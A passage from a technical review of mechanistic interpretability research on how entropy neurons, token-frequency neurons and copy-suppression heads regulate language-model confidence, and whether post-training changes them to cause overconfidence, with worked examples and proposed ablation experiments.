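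| Length of the write, relative to the stream | Equivalent temperature | Probability of A | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 84% | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 84% | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 81% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 73% | 0.75 |
| √3 (about 1.73) | 2 | 63% | 0.91 |
| 3 | 3.16 | 52% | 1.02 |

An entropy neuron that adds only a short vector to the residual stream has almost no effect, because the increase in the stream's length depends on the square of the vector's length. This is why entropy neurons need such large weights.

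The calculation assumes that the write is perpendicular to the stream. If the stream already has a part in the null space, the effect also depends on the write's direction. For example, if the part of the stream that affects the logits has length 3 and the part in the null space has length 4, the total length is 5. Adding another 4 in the same null-space direction raises the total to √(3² + 8²), or about 8.5, and shrinks the logits by 41%. Adding 4 in the opposite direction cancels the null-space part, which reduces the total to 3 and enlarges the logits by 67%.

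Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with this opposite effect. It is one layer earlier, and its output weights point in nearly the opposite direction to the first neuron's (cosine −0.89). Raising its activation reduced the stream's norm and lowered the entropy. Raising the first neuron's activation also sometimes lowered the entropy, and they suspected that the mechanism was more complicated than a temperature. This could happen if the stream already had a large null-space component pointing the other way, which the neuron's output would cancel.

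LayerNorm's learned offset, which the formula left out, adds a fixed amount to each logit after the division, so it doesn't shrink with the rest. Suppose token A has a logit of 4, all from the residual stream, while token B has 3.5, with 2 from the stream and 1.5 from the offset. Halving the stream's part lowers A to 2 and B to 2.5, so B now ranks above A. An entropy neuron in GPT-2 or Pythia can therefore reorder tokens whose logits are close but whose offsets differ. Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which has no offset.

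### Separating the direct effect from the normalisation

If entropy neurons work through the final normalisation, removing one should matter much less when the divisor can't respond. Stolfo and colleagues tested this with mean ablation, taking each neuron's average activation over a sample of text as the replacement. They did this in two ways:

- **Total effect:** ablate the neuron, recompute the divisor in the normalisation from the altered stream, and measure the absolute change in the loss on each token.
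- **Direct effect:** ablate the neuron in the same way, but keep the divisor from the original run.

The share of the effect that goes through the normalisation is 1 − direct effect ÷ total effect. If ablating a neuron changes the loss by an average of 0.020 nats when the normalisation divisor can change (the total effect) and 0.004 nats when it is frozen (the direct effect), that share is 80%.

On 25,600 tokens of web text, the total and direct effects of 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small did not differ significantly, but the six entropy neurons had much larger total effects than direct effects. Across the last layer, the neurons with the highest ρ also had the largest share of their effect going through the normalisation. That share was about 80% for the entropy neurons of GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B. Most of the effect in Pythia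 and Gemma therefore remains when the divisor is frozen, so even their strongest entropy neurons also shift the logits of particular tokens. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that architecture and training settings may account for the difference, but did not investigate further.

Mean ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its average, so it measures only the effect of variation around that average. A neuron that was always equally active, as Katz and Belinkov imagined, would show no effect, even though it lowered every logit on every token. This matters when comparing base and tuned models, because if post-training changed a neuron's average activation, mean ablation within each model could miss the change.

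Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) provide an independent check in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced the standard deviation in every LayerNorm of the GPT-2 models with a fixed number, one block at a time, fine-tuning as they went so the model could recover. With a fixed divisor, extra length in the null space can't change the logits, and they confirmed that the entropy neurons were inactive in the resulting models.

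On text containing only characters that appeared in the fine-tuning data, the models' loss was just 0.03 to 0.10 nats per token higher than that of the best comparison model. GPT-2 models can therefore work without entropy neurons with only a small increase in average loss, at least after some retraining, during which other components may have taken over the neurons' function. On a broader set of texts, however, the largest model's average loss rose to 130 nats because it was extremely overconfident on a few sequences. Unusual characters in those texts may have caused this failure, so it is weak evidence about entropy neurons.

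Baroni and colleagues also measured how much the normalisation matters for attention heads. In the original GPT-2 Small, keeping the normalisation's divisor fixed made estimates of each head's effect on the correct token's logit wrong by an average of 49% of the true effect. Heads change the length of the residual stream, as does anything else that adds a large vector to it. Post-training could therefore rescale the logits through the same normalisation without changing any entropy neurons.

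### Repeated text and hedging

The experiments above changed entropy neurons' activations directly. Stolfo and colleagues also studied when these neurons become active without intervention, using repeated text. When a passage occurs a second time, attention heads called induction heads find the earlier occurrence and predict the token that followed it, often with high confidence. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100 tokens of web text to make a 200-token sequence and tracked the six neurons in GPT-2 Small. The activations of four neurons changed substantially in the second half.

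Neuron 11.2378 had the largest effect. Stolfo and colleagues "clipped" it by resetting its activation to the average from the first half whenever it rose above that. Entropy in the second half then fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making the model much less confident. Entropy is already low in repeated text, though, so a 70% fall may be small in nats. In ordinary web text with a repeated run of six tokens, clipping the neuron lowered entropy by up to 20%.

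On ordinary text, neuron 11.2378 raises the loss slightly when the model's top prediction is right and lowers it, sometimes by a lot, when the model is confidently wrong. In one example, the model wrongly predicted with near certainty that "otherapy" would follow "Mes", and the neuron reduced the resulting jump in loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B, 31.3228, shows the same pattern.

In the three-token example, halving the logits raises the loss from 0.17 to 0.46 nats if the next token is A, and lowers it from 3.17 to 1.96 nats if the next token is C. If only A or C ever came next, halving the logits would reduce the average loss when A came next less than about 80% of the time, and increase it when A came next more often than that. An entropy neuron therefore improves predictions only if it is active in the right contexts, and the rest of the network determines when it is active.

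Stolfo and colleagues traced part of what controls entropy neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 Small. When they disabled the most important induction head by making it attend only to the first token of the sequence, the neuron's average activation fell from about 9 to about 4. When they replaced the head's output with its average over repeated text, the activation fell only to about 8. That average carries no information about which token to copy, so the neuron seems to respond mainly to a general signal that the text is repeating. The signal probably reaches the neuron through other components, since the head's direct contribution to it was small or negative. Changes to the head or to those components could therefore alter the neuron's activity.

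### What entropy neurons can and cannot do to calibration

An entropy neuron rescales the logits separately at each token position. The rescaling would be uniform if the neuron's activation were constant, but if the activation depended on the topic, some topics would get a higher effective temperature than others. Damage to entropy neurons could therefore produce either uniform or varying rescaling. In either case, the odds among the less likely tokens should also become more extreme, as they did at the low temperature in the previous section.

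Kadavath and colleagues needed a temperature of 2.5 to recalibrate their RLHF models. Losing null-space writes would enlarge the logits by that factor only if the base model's residual stream were 2.5 times as long with those writes as without them. The null-space part would then make up 1 − 1 ÷ 2.5², or 84%, of the stream's squared length. Anyone with a base model's weights can measure that share, and a much smaller share would rule out the loss of null-space writes as the explanation for a change that large.

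Ablating the strongest single neuron in LLaMA2 7B changed the entropy by only about 0.03 nats on average. Lovering and colleagues found that entropy was 0.25 to 0.82 nats lower in tuned models than in base models, a difference at least eight times as large. The two results come from different tasks and models, and several neurons could change together, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale.

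In principle, entropy neurons can't reorder answers, except through LayerNorm's offset. Stolfo and colleagues found that ablating them in LLaMA2 7B rarely changed the top token. But the principle holds only if the null space doesn't affect which token ranks highest, and a low LogitVar and small singular values don't guarantee that. Both measures count all tokens equally, while a prediction usually depends on a few. If a neuron's output raised one leading token's logit by 1 and lowered its rival's by 1, it would barely affect an average over 50,000 tokens, but it would turn a 50–50 prediction into 88–12.

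Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested this in ten base models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. For each text, Xu took the part of the final state that lay in the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values and replaced it with its average. As a control, Xu made changes of the same length in random directions. The replacement moved the logits less overall than the control did, but altered the predicted probabilities and the loss several times as much on average. The directions with the smallest singular values also carried a large share of the difference between the two most likely tokens. The result held in most comparisons for two tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the post-trained Qwen3 8B.

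Xu's result doesn't refute the temperature account. Stolfo and colleagues used a narrower band of 1–2% of the directions, and Xu changed everything in the 5% band at once instead of ablating entropy neurons. A minority of texts also produced most of the average effect. Still, a high ρ alone doesn't show that a neuron preserves the order of the leading tokens. Comparisons of base and tuned models should check this by ablating the neuron with the divisor frozen and looking at the leading tokens.

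It is also unclear how much entropy neurons affect calibration as measured in the previous section. Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no precise definition of confidence and use entropy and a prediction's distance from the overall token frequencies as proxies. They studied next-token prediction in models of up to 7 billion parameters and left question answering and reasoning to later work. They also expect that other components help regulate confidence. They showed that some neurons lower confidence and reduce the loss on confident mistakes, but they did not show that removing those neurons would raise a model's calibration error on a test such as MMLU.

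## Entropy neurons compared in base and tuned models

Post-training can worsen calibration through entropy neurons only if it changes the neurons themselves or their effect on the output. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* finds almost no change in the neurons across three families of open-weight models, and concludes that they can't explain why base and tuned models differ in confidence. The finding is sound, but it covers only the neurons' output weights, so it doesn't show that their effect on the output is unchanged.

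### The same ten neurons before and after tuning

The researchers compared three base models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3, with the tuned versions that their developers released. They also compared Llama 3.1 and Mistral with versions that had only instruction tuning, on data from the open Tülu recipes, for a total of five pairs.

The entropy neurons were chosen separately in each model, from the MLP of the last layer. They are the ten neurons with the lowest LogitVar among the 25% with the largest output weights. A low LogitVar means that a neuron's output weights affect all tokens nearly evenly. The neurons on both models' lists were counted, and the two models were compared on these neurons' ratio of weight norm ÷ |log(LogitVar)|, which combines the two selection criteria in one number. This ratio averages 0.088 over all the entropy neurons.

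| Base model and its tuned version | Neurons on both lists of ten | Average difference in the combined number | Difference as a share of 0.088 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, fully tuned | 9 | 0.001712 | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fully tuned | 8 | 0.000815 | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning only | 10 | 0.000112 | 0.1% |
| Mistral 7B, fully tuned | 9 | 0.000030 | 0.03% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction tuning only | 8 | 0.000089 | 0.1% |

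This much overlap is very unlikely to arise by chance. The last layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, so the first step leaves 3,584. Two random lists of ten drawn from those 3,584 would share 0.03 neurons on average. The loss of one or two neurons from the list may not mean much, since a tiny change in weights can move a neuron from tenth place to eleventh.

The table doesn't show which stage of post-training changes the neurons more. In Llama 3.1, the fully tuned model differs more from the base model than the instruction-tuned one does, but in Mistral the instruction-tuned model differs more. Other groups trained the instruction-tuned models from the same base models, so they aren't earlier versions of the developers' models.

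The combined number is also not very sensitive to changes in LogitVar, because it uses a logarithm. If a neuron's LogitVar is 0.00001, doubling it raises the combined number by only 6%. A difference of 1% could therefore come from a 12% change in LogitVar, and the 1.9% in Llama 2 from a change of about 25%. The paper doesn't specify whether it averages absolute or signed differences. If they are signed, increases in some neurons would cancel decreases in others. Still, a 25% increase from 0.00001 to 0.0000125 would leave LogitVar close to zero, so the neuron would remain an entropy neuron.

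### Which neurons the test covers, and what it lacks

The selection rule may leave out some of the relevant neurons. The observation that entropy neurons have large weights comes from GPT-2, but *Context Copying Modulation* reports that in Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of Llama 3.1 8B, neurons with a low LogitVar and a high ρ (the fraction of the weight norm in the null space) have smaller weights than other neurons. The rule first discards the 75% of neurons with the smallest weights, so it could drop many of these. Dropping them may not be a mistake, because a neuron with small weights needs a high activation to add a long vector to the residual stream. Only ablation can show which set of neurons affects confidence more.

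The test also has no control group. Post-training is short compared with pretraining and starts from the pretrained weights, so it may leave almost any group of neurons defined by its weights nearly intact. The paper's plots of weight norm and LogitVar for every neuron in the last layer suggest this, since the researchers describe the distributions as "very similar" across base and tuned models. A simple control would be the ten large-weight neurons with the highest LogitVar. If nine of those also stayed on the list after tuning, the overlap among entropy neurons would reflect how little the last layer's weights change in general.

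Behaviour can also change a lot while the last layer barely changes. In the same paper, base Llama 3.1 8B refused 21% of a set of harmful requests, while the fully tuned model refused 98%. The two models share eight of their ten entropy neurons, and their last-layer weights look much alike.

Small changes in weights can have a large effect if they all push in the same direction. Suppose a neuron takes a weighted sum of 4,096 entries, each about 1 in size after normalisation, with weights of about 0.02. If training changes every weight by 0.001, and the signs of the changes match those of the entries, the sum moves by about 4.1, compared with typically 0.06 if the signs are random. In both cases the length of the weight vector changes by only about 0.1%, provided the changes don't line up with the existing weights. Training moves weights in whatever direction lowers its loss, so the signs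 of the changes aren't random.

Finally, the paper relies on earlier work for the difference in confidence between base and tuned models, and doesn't measure it in these five pairs. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a difference in calibration for Llama 3.1 8B. For the other pairs, the size of the effect that entropy neurons might explain is unknown.

### What can change while the output weights stay the same

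Llama and Mistral models have gated MLPs, in which each neuron has three weight vectors. The neuron uses each of the first two to compute a weighted sum of the normalised stream, then applies a nonlinear function to one sum and multiplies the result by the other to get its activation. The third vector contains the output weights. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* compares only the output weights, so the 4,096 small changes in the example could occur in either of the other two vectors without affecting the paper's results.

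The comparison would also miss one kind of change in the output weights. If a neuron's output weights rotate from one direction in the null space to another, weight norm and LogitVar stay the same, but the rotation can change whether the neuron increases or decreases the norm of the residual stream. A large rotation seems unlikely after light training. The paper doesn't report the cosine similarity between each neuron's base and tuned output weights, which is easy to calculate and would show whether they had rotated.

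The activation can also change with all three vectors fixed, because earlier layers may supply a different input. In the previous section's example, tokens A, B and C have logits of 4, 2 and 1 before an entropy neuron adds a vector √3 times as long as the rest of the stream. That halves the logits and gives A a probability of 63%. Suppose that, after post-training, the input no longer activates the neuron. Its output weights are the same, so it is on both lists and the combined number hasn't changed. But the neuron adds nothing, so the logits stay at 4, 2 and 1, and A's probability is 84%. If A is right 63% of the time in such cases, the model has gone from well calibrated to overconfident by 21 percentage points.

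The neuron can also lose part of its effect while its activation stays the same. If post-training doubles the length of the rest of the stream without changing its direction, the neuron's vector is then 0.87 times as long as the rest. The equivalent temperature falls from 2 to 1.32, and A's probability rises to 76%.

Changes outside the neurons could also raise confidence. LogitVar uses cosines, which don't depend on length, so multiplying the whole unembedding matrix by 1.5 wouldn't affect it, although every logit would be 1.5 times as large. In models with RMSNorm, multiplying the learned scale of the final normalisation by 1.5 would have the same effect. The paper's conclusion would then be correct, because the overconfidence wouldn't come from entropy neurons, but its comparison would give the same result if the neuron had stopped being active.

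In these models, post-training doesn't erase the entropy neurons compared or greatly shrink their output weights. Even if the whole 1.9% difference in Llama 2, the largest in the table, came from shorter output weights, it would explain little. In the example, shortening the vector by 2% would raise A's probability only from 62.9% to 63.3%. Kadavath and colleagues found far more overconfidence than that in their RLHF models, and correcting it took a temperature of 2.5. If entropy neurons are responsible, the cause must lie in their activations or in the rest of the stream.

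### Ablations after further training

Baroni and colleagues provide direct evidence that entropy neurons can lose their effect even when they keep their weights. They compared three versions of GPT-2 Medium: the original, one given ordinary fine-tuning on web text for 500 steps, and one in which they replaced the divisors in LayerNorm with fixed numbers. They ranked the neurons in the last layer by weight norm divided by LogitVar, and the same three ranked highest in all three versions. They then ablated those three neurons together.

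| Version of GPT-2 Medium | Same top three neurons | Effect of ablating them |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Entropy falls by over 3%, loss changes by about 0.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Yes | Similar, but smaller |
| Fine-tuning with fixed divisors | Yes | None |

Comparing the weights alone would show almost no difference between these versions. The version with fixed divisors is artificial, since post-training leaves the normalisation in place, so the ordinary fine-tuned version is more relevant. It has the same architecture and entropy neurons as the original, but those neurons matter less.

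Baroni and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuning settings made the entropy neurons less effective. They also noticed that the null space of the unembedding was slightly smaller after fine-tuning, which may have contributed, but they left this for further investigation. Because they trained on ordinary web text, their result shows only that fine-tuning can weaken entropy neurons, not that instruction tuning or RLHF does so.

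The same experiments give some evidence that losing entropy neurons harms calibration. The version of GPT-2 Medium with fixed divisors, in which the entropy neurons no longer worked, was more confident than the original (average entropy of 2.53 nats, down from 2.86) and less well calibrated (ECE of 0.034, up from about 0.019). The paper prints the original's ECE as 0.0019, but with a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020. Losing the neurons probably isn't the whole reason for these changes, because fixing the divisors affected every layer. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the top three neurons of the ordinary fine-tuned version brought its entropy to the level of the version with fixed divisors, but their losses still differed by about 0.06 nats.

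Entropy can fall without loss of calibration. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the entropy of GPT-2 XL from 2.396 to 2.358 nats, while its expected calibration error (ECE) stayed at 0.022. A comparison of base and tuned models should therefore measure both entropy and calibration.

*INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from models that have been through full post-training. It studies retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model receives documents along with the question and should answer from them. All six models were tuned, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The paper reports ablations for three models on questions about a passage of text. Ablating 30 entropy neurons, identified by low LogitVar, consistently lowered the entropy of the answers. Ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer made almost no difference.

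Entropy neurons therefore still reduce confidence after post-training, at least in these models, so they haven't become inactive. They may have become less active, but Kuleshova and colleagues did not run the corresponding base models, so they can't tell whether the neurons had more effect before tuning. They also didn't freeze the divisor in the final normalisation or measure ECE after the ablation.

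Kuleshova and colleagues' results suggest that part of what activates entropy neurons survives post-training. Stolfo and colleagues had found that induction heads, which copy from earlier text, help activate an entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small. When Kuleshova and colleagues ablated the five strongest induction heads, the entropy neurons typically became less active in all three models. Ablating random heads had little effect on the neurons.

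Induction heads thus make the model more confident in the answer they copy, but they also activate entropy neurons, which make it less confident. Kuleshova and colleagues argue that this is why correct answers taken from the documents can still have high entropy. If so, entropy neurons may make a model underconfident on such answers, and a fall in their activity could improve calibration.

### Comparing the neurons' effects directly

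Baroni and colleagues compared ablations before and after further training, but not after post-training. Kuleshova and colleagues ran ablations after post-training, but had no base models to compare with. An experiment that combined the two would have four steps:

1. Run a base model and its tuned version on exactly the same tokens, such as MMLU questions in a plain prompt, and record the entropy neurons' activations and the length of the residual stream. A second run could put the same questions inside the chat template for both models.
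2. Ablate the entropy neurons in each model twice, with the divisor in the final normalisation free to change and then frozen, to isolate the effect that goes through the normalisation.
3. Swap the activations. At each token, give the entropy neurons in the tuned model the activations they had in the base model, and then do the reverse.
4. Record accuracy, entropy and ECE after every intervention.

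The ablations in both models should use the same replacement values, for example the neurons' average activations in the base model, so that the comparison also captures any change in those averages after tuning. The swap is fairly easy to interpret because the neurons are in the last layer, so there are no later neurons or heads for it to affect.

Swapping the entropy neurons' activations between the base and tuned models would test whether changes in these neurons contribute to the loss of calibration. On MMLU with a plain prompt, tuning raises the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B by 0.051. If giving the tuned model the base model's activations for these neurons lowered its ECE by 0.013, their changed activity would account for about a quarter of the increase. The reverse swap should then make the base model more overconfident.

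The experiment needs a control because almost anything that makes an overconfident model less confident, including a slightly higher temperature, lowers its ECE. It should repeat every step with random neurons from the same layer whose weights are equally large. If swapping their activations lowers ECE just as much, the result isn't specific to entropy neurons.

*Context Copying Modulation* uses such a control, though its random sets are not matched for weight size. The researchers gave base models a false statement, such as that Paris is the capital of Italy, and checked whether ablating entropy neurons made the model switch between repeating the statement and answering from memory. They compared the result with ablations of 100 random sets of equally many neurons. Ablating the entropy neurons changed more answers than ablating about 99% of the random sets in Llama 3 8B, and about 91% in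 Mistral 7B v0.1. With only one random set, the researchers could easily have overestimated or underestimated how unusual the entropy neurons were.

The main possible results would point to different causes:

| Activations in the tuned model | Effect of ablation through the normalisation | Tuned model's ECE with the base model's activations | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower than in the base model | Smaller than in the base model | Falls by more than in the controls | Less active entropy neurons cause part of the overconfidence |
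| About the same | Smaller | Hardly changes | The rest of the stream has changed, so the neurons have less effect |
| About the same | About the same | Hardly changes | The overconfidence comes from elsewhere |
| Higher | Larger | Rises | The neurons offset part of the overconfidence |

If the neurons were as active in the tuned model as in the base model but had less effect, swapping activations between the models couldn't show whether this matters for calibration, because the activations would already be about equal. A further test could increase the activations in the tuned model until the neurons' combined vector was as long, relative to the rest of the residual stream, as in the base model. If ECE then fell by more than it did when the same test was run on random neurons, the neurons' weaker effect would be part of the cause of the tuned model's miscalibration, even though tuning had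 changed neither their weights nor their activations.

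## Token-frequency neurons and copy-suppression heads, and what tuning may do to them

Token-frequency neurons and copy-suppression heads adjust confidence by changing the logits of particular tokens, unlike entropy neurons, which leave the ranking of tokens almost unchanged. The neurons raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is, and the heads lower the logit of a token that the model is about to repeat from the context. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* compared entropy neurons in base models and their tuned versions, but no published study appears to have done the same for these two components. Any claim about what tuning does to them therefore rests on analogy with other neurons and heads.

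### Moving the output towards token frequencies

A model that knew nothing about the context could do no better than give each token its overall frequency in the training text. Stolfo and colleagues suspected that models fall back on these frequencies when they are unsure. They tested this in Pythia 410M, because its training corpus, the Pile, is public and they could count the tokens. The higher the entropy of the model's output, the closer it tended to be to the token frequencies. They measured the distance as a KL divergence:

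distance = Σ frequency × ln(frequency ÷ model's probability)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It becomes large when the model gives almost no probability to common tokens, which happens whenever it puts nearly all its probability on a single token.

Stolfo and colleagues then turned the frequencies into a direction, v, that they could compare with the logits. They took the logarithm of each token's frequency and subtracted the average log frequency over the vocabulary, so common tokens have positive entries in v and rare tokens have negative ones. Adding a positive multiple of v to the logits favours common tokens, and subtracting it favours rare ones.

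To find neurons that work through this direction, they ablated each neuron in the last layer twice. The first was an ordinary mean ablation. The second did the same, but added back just enough of v to restore the logits' original projection on it:

adjusted logits = ablated logits + v × (original logits · v − ablated logits · v) ÷ |v|²

If a neuron affects the output only along v, this adjustment undoes the ablation completely. For five neurons in Pythia 410M, it removed a substantial part of the ablation's effect on the loss. Ablating such neurons also changed the output's distance from the token frequencies about as much as ablating some entropy neurons did. GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B have token-frequency neurons too. The method doesn't separate them perfectly from entropy neurons, because a neuron that shrinks all the logits also shrinks their projection on v, and the adjustment restores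 that part.

One of the five, neuron 23.417, lowers confidence in an unexpected way. When it is more active, the output moves towards the token frequencies and entropy rises. One would expect such a neuron to promote common tokens, but its output weights point against v, so it suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model, on average, predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency warrants. A vocabulary of three tokens shows how this works:

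| Token | Frequency | Entry in v | Probability without the neuron | Probability with the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.83 | 70% | 60% |
| B | 30% | 0.14 | 25% | 30% |
| C | 10% | −0.96 | 5% | 10% |
| Entropy | | | 0.74 nats | 0.90 nats |

Without the neuron, the logits here are 1.5 times v, which exaggerates the differences in frequency. The neuron subtracts half of v, so the output matches the frequencies exactly.

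The same write can also raise confidence. If the context had led the model to give A, B and C probabilities of 10%, 20% and 70%, subtracting half of v would change them to 5%, 13% and 82%. A token-frequency neuron therefore lowers confidence only where the most likely tokens are more common than the alternatives, whereas an entropy neuron that increases the norm of the residual stream lowers it whichever token is most likely.

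This makes token-frequency neurons an unlikely cause of the calibration loss on MMLU. If the four answer letters were equally common, such a neuron would move all their logits by the same amount and leave their odds unchanged. If "A" were twice as common as "D", subtracting half of v would turn a 50–50 choice between them into 41% for "A" and 59% for "D". That shift would lower the model's confidence in some letters and raise it in others, but tuned models are overconfident in general. The neurons could matter more for open-ended text, where common and rare words compete.

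### Which frequencies apply after tuning

Researchers could compare entropy neurons before and after tuning using only the weights. Comparing token-frequency neurons also requires a reference distribution, and tuning changes which distribution is appropriate. A base model predicts web pages, books and code, while a tuned model mostly writes assistant-style answers.

Suppose the tuned model's own text is 40% A, 50% B and 10% C. The frequency direction calculated from this text has a cosine of 0.87 with the old one. A neuron that wrote exactly along the old direction, and that tuning didn't change, would now have a component perpendicular to the new direction about half as long as its whole output. The ablation test would count the effect of that component as unrelated to frequency, so the neuron would seem to have changed. Using the old frequencies for both models avoids this problem and shows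 whether the neuron still has its old function, but not whether it brings the tuned model closer to the frequencies of the text that model now writes.

Those new frequencies also depend on the prompts, since programming questions will produce many more brackets than medical ones. For many models, even the old frequencies are unavailable, because the developer hasn't published the training corpus. One can estimate them from another corpus, but the estimates will be worst for rare tokens, and v gives every token equal weight. A tenfold error in the frequency of an obscure token shifts its entry in v by 2.3, just as it would for "the".

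Researchers can partly measure how far tuning shifts token frequencies. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) takes a tuned model's response and finds the rank of each token in the base model's predictions at the same position. One could then check whether the tokens that tuning promotes are common or rare. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) made a related comparison for reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Where the base and tuned models' predictions differed strongly, the tuned model's top token was rarely one that the base model had given a very low probability. This kind of training mostly shifts probability among tokens that were already plausible, although many small shifts could still add up to a different frequency profile.

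Research on grammar shows that tuning can change how a model's output depends on frequency. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) measured how often a response reuses syntactic rules from the preceding turn of a conversation, in eight pretrained and eight instruction-tuned models. The tuned models reused more, and the difference was larger for more frequent rules. The study measured syntactic rules rather than tokens and didn't examine neurons, so it gives only a reason to suspect that tuning could change frequency-related components.

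A neuron's effect on each token also depends on the unembedding matrix. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) compared the matrix's main directions before and after tuning. In Gemma 2 2B, they were virtually identical. In a Qwen model, several directions changed from representing punctuation and brackets to representing words in Turkish, Korean and English. When two directions have nearly equal singular values, a tiny change in the matrix can mix them, so the Qwen result needn't mean a large change in weights. Still, a comparison of base and tuned models should compute each neuron's effect on the logits using each model's own matrix.

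The choice of test text also matters. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) found that the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B had similar activations on web text, but on a set of instructions, their later-layer activations were much less similar. A test on web text alone could miss a change in last-layer neurons.

Pythia and Dolly would make a convenient first test. Dolly is an instruction-tuned Pythia, the token frequencies in Pythia's training data, the Pile, are known, and Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues found much lower entropy in Dolly than in Pythia. The models they compared are larger than those in which Stolfo and colleagues found token-frequency neurons, so researchers would first have to locate the neurons.

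### How a copy-suppression head works

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied attention head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small (L10H7). Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier layers, which tend to copy words from the context, predict "love" again. The head detects this prediction, attends to the earlier "love", and writes a vector that lowers the logit for "love". This leaves more probability for "war".

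An attention head has one set of weights that determines where it attends and another that determines what it writes, so McDougall and colleagues could check the two halves of the mechanism separately. In an artificial test, they gave the head the prediction of a single token and let it attend to any token in the vocabulary. For 96% of tokens, it attended most strongly to the predicted token itself. For 85% of tokens, when the head attends to the token, that token's own logit is among the ten it lowers most.

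They then measured how much of the head's behaviour on web text this mechanism explains. They removed everything from the head's output except the part that lowers the logits of context tokens that the model already predicts strongly. The KL divergence from the original model's output distribution was 76.9% smaller than when they removed the whole head, and 88.1% smaller on the 1% of tokens where the head matters most. These percentages describe the head's direct effect on the output, not how much of GPT-2's confidence it controls.

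L10H7 also acts on repeated sequences of random tokens, where it lowers the logit of the token that induction heads copy. GPT-2 Medium has similar heads, and Pythia models have weaker ones. Unlike GPT-2, Pythia uses separate matrices for embedding and unembedding, so the mechanism doesn't depend on sharing one matrix. McDougall and colleagues did not work out the mechanism in these other models.

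### Whether copy suppression improves calibration

Most attention heads in GPT-2 Small lower entropy and make the model more overconfident. McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 raises entropy and reduces overconfidence more than any other head. They measured overconfidence by comparing the model's calibration curve with that of a model that is always completely certain, on a scale where 0 is perfect calibration and 1 is complete overconfidence. They also write that removing L10H7's direct effect turns the model from overconfident to underconfident. This contradicts their finding that the head reduces overconfidence, so they probably swapped the two words.

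In this measure, unlike in ECE, overconfidence at some confidence levels can cancel underconfidence at others, so a badly calibrated model can score 0. The measure also covers only next-token prediction. McDougall and colleagues doubted that the head's purpose is calibration. It may have developed during training because it stops naive copying, with better calibration as a by-product.

The order in which these abilities develop fits that second account. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed Pythia models through pretraining on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". Early in training, the models ranked "John" above "Mary" because the heads that copy the repeated name were already active, while the head that later lowers its probability was almost inactive. In the 160M model, that head gave the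 second "John" less than 1% of its attention when the model was most often wrong. A thousand steps later, the share was 85% and the model was recovering. Dahiya and Blondin chose these heads for their effect on this one task, so the heads may not perform copy suppression on text in general.

If tuning weakened copy suppression, it could raise confidence on multiple-choice tests, though nobody has shown that copy-suppression heads act on answer letters. The option letters appear in the prompt, so the model repeats one of them when it answers. Losing a head that lowered the preferred letter's logit would raise that letter's probability but leave the odds among the other letters unchanged. Preference training that rewards the leading answer has the same effect, so those odds could help distinguish a lost copy-suppression head from a lost entropy neuron, but not from such training.

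Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, show that attention heads can affect calibration on such tests in newer models. They switched off a few heads, typically six to eight, in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, and report lower ECE on five multiple-choice benchmarks with accuracy preserved. Some of these heads supported confident wrong answers, while others didn't support confident right ones. The second group could include copy-suppression heads, since these lower the model's confidence in its leading token. The method doesn't distinguish copy-suppression heads from the rest or compare base and tuned models.

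### Self-repair makes single-head ablations misleading

When researchers ablate one component, later components often compensate, an effect known as self-repair. Copy suppression causes some of it. Suppose one head adds 3 to the logit of a name by copying it, and a copy-suppression head then subtracts 1, for a net gain of 2. If the copying head is ablated, the copy-suppression head has nothing to suppress and no longer subtracts 1. The logit therefore falls by 2 rather than 3, which makes the copying head look less important than it is.

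McDougall and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 Small on sentences like the one about Mary and John. They ablated the three main heads that copy the correct name and added up how much all later heads compensated. Together, L10H7 and a second copy-suppression head, L11H10, accounted for 39% of the compensation. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which start copying the name once the main heads stop.

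When L10H7 is ablated, the other copy-suppression head, L11H10, also partly compensates. Tokens that L10H7 would have suppressed are still strongly predicted when they reach L11H10, so it suppresses them more. This could distort a comparison of base and tuned models. Suppose L10H7 lowers a logit by 1 in both models, but when it is ablated, L11H10 makes up for 0.2 of that in the base model and 0.6 in the tuned one. Ablating L10H7 would then change the logit by 0.8 in the base model and 0.4 in the tuned model, and the head would seem to have lost half its strength, although only the compensation had changed. Researchers can avoid this by holding all later heads at their original outputs, or by ablating both copy-suppression heads together.

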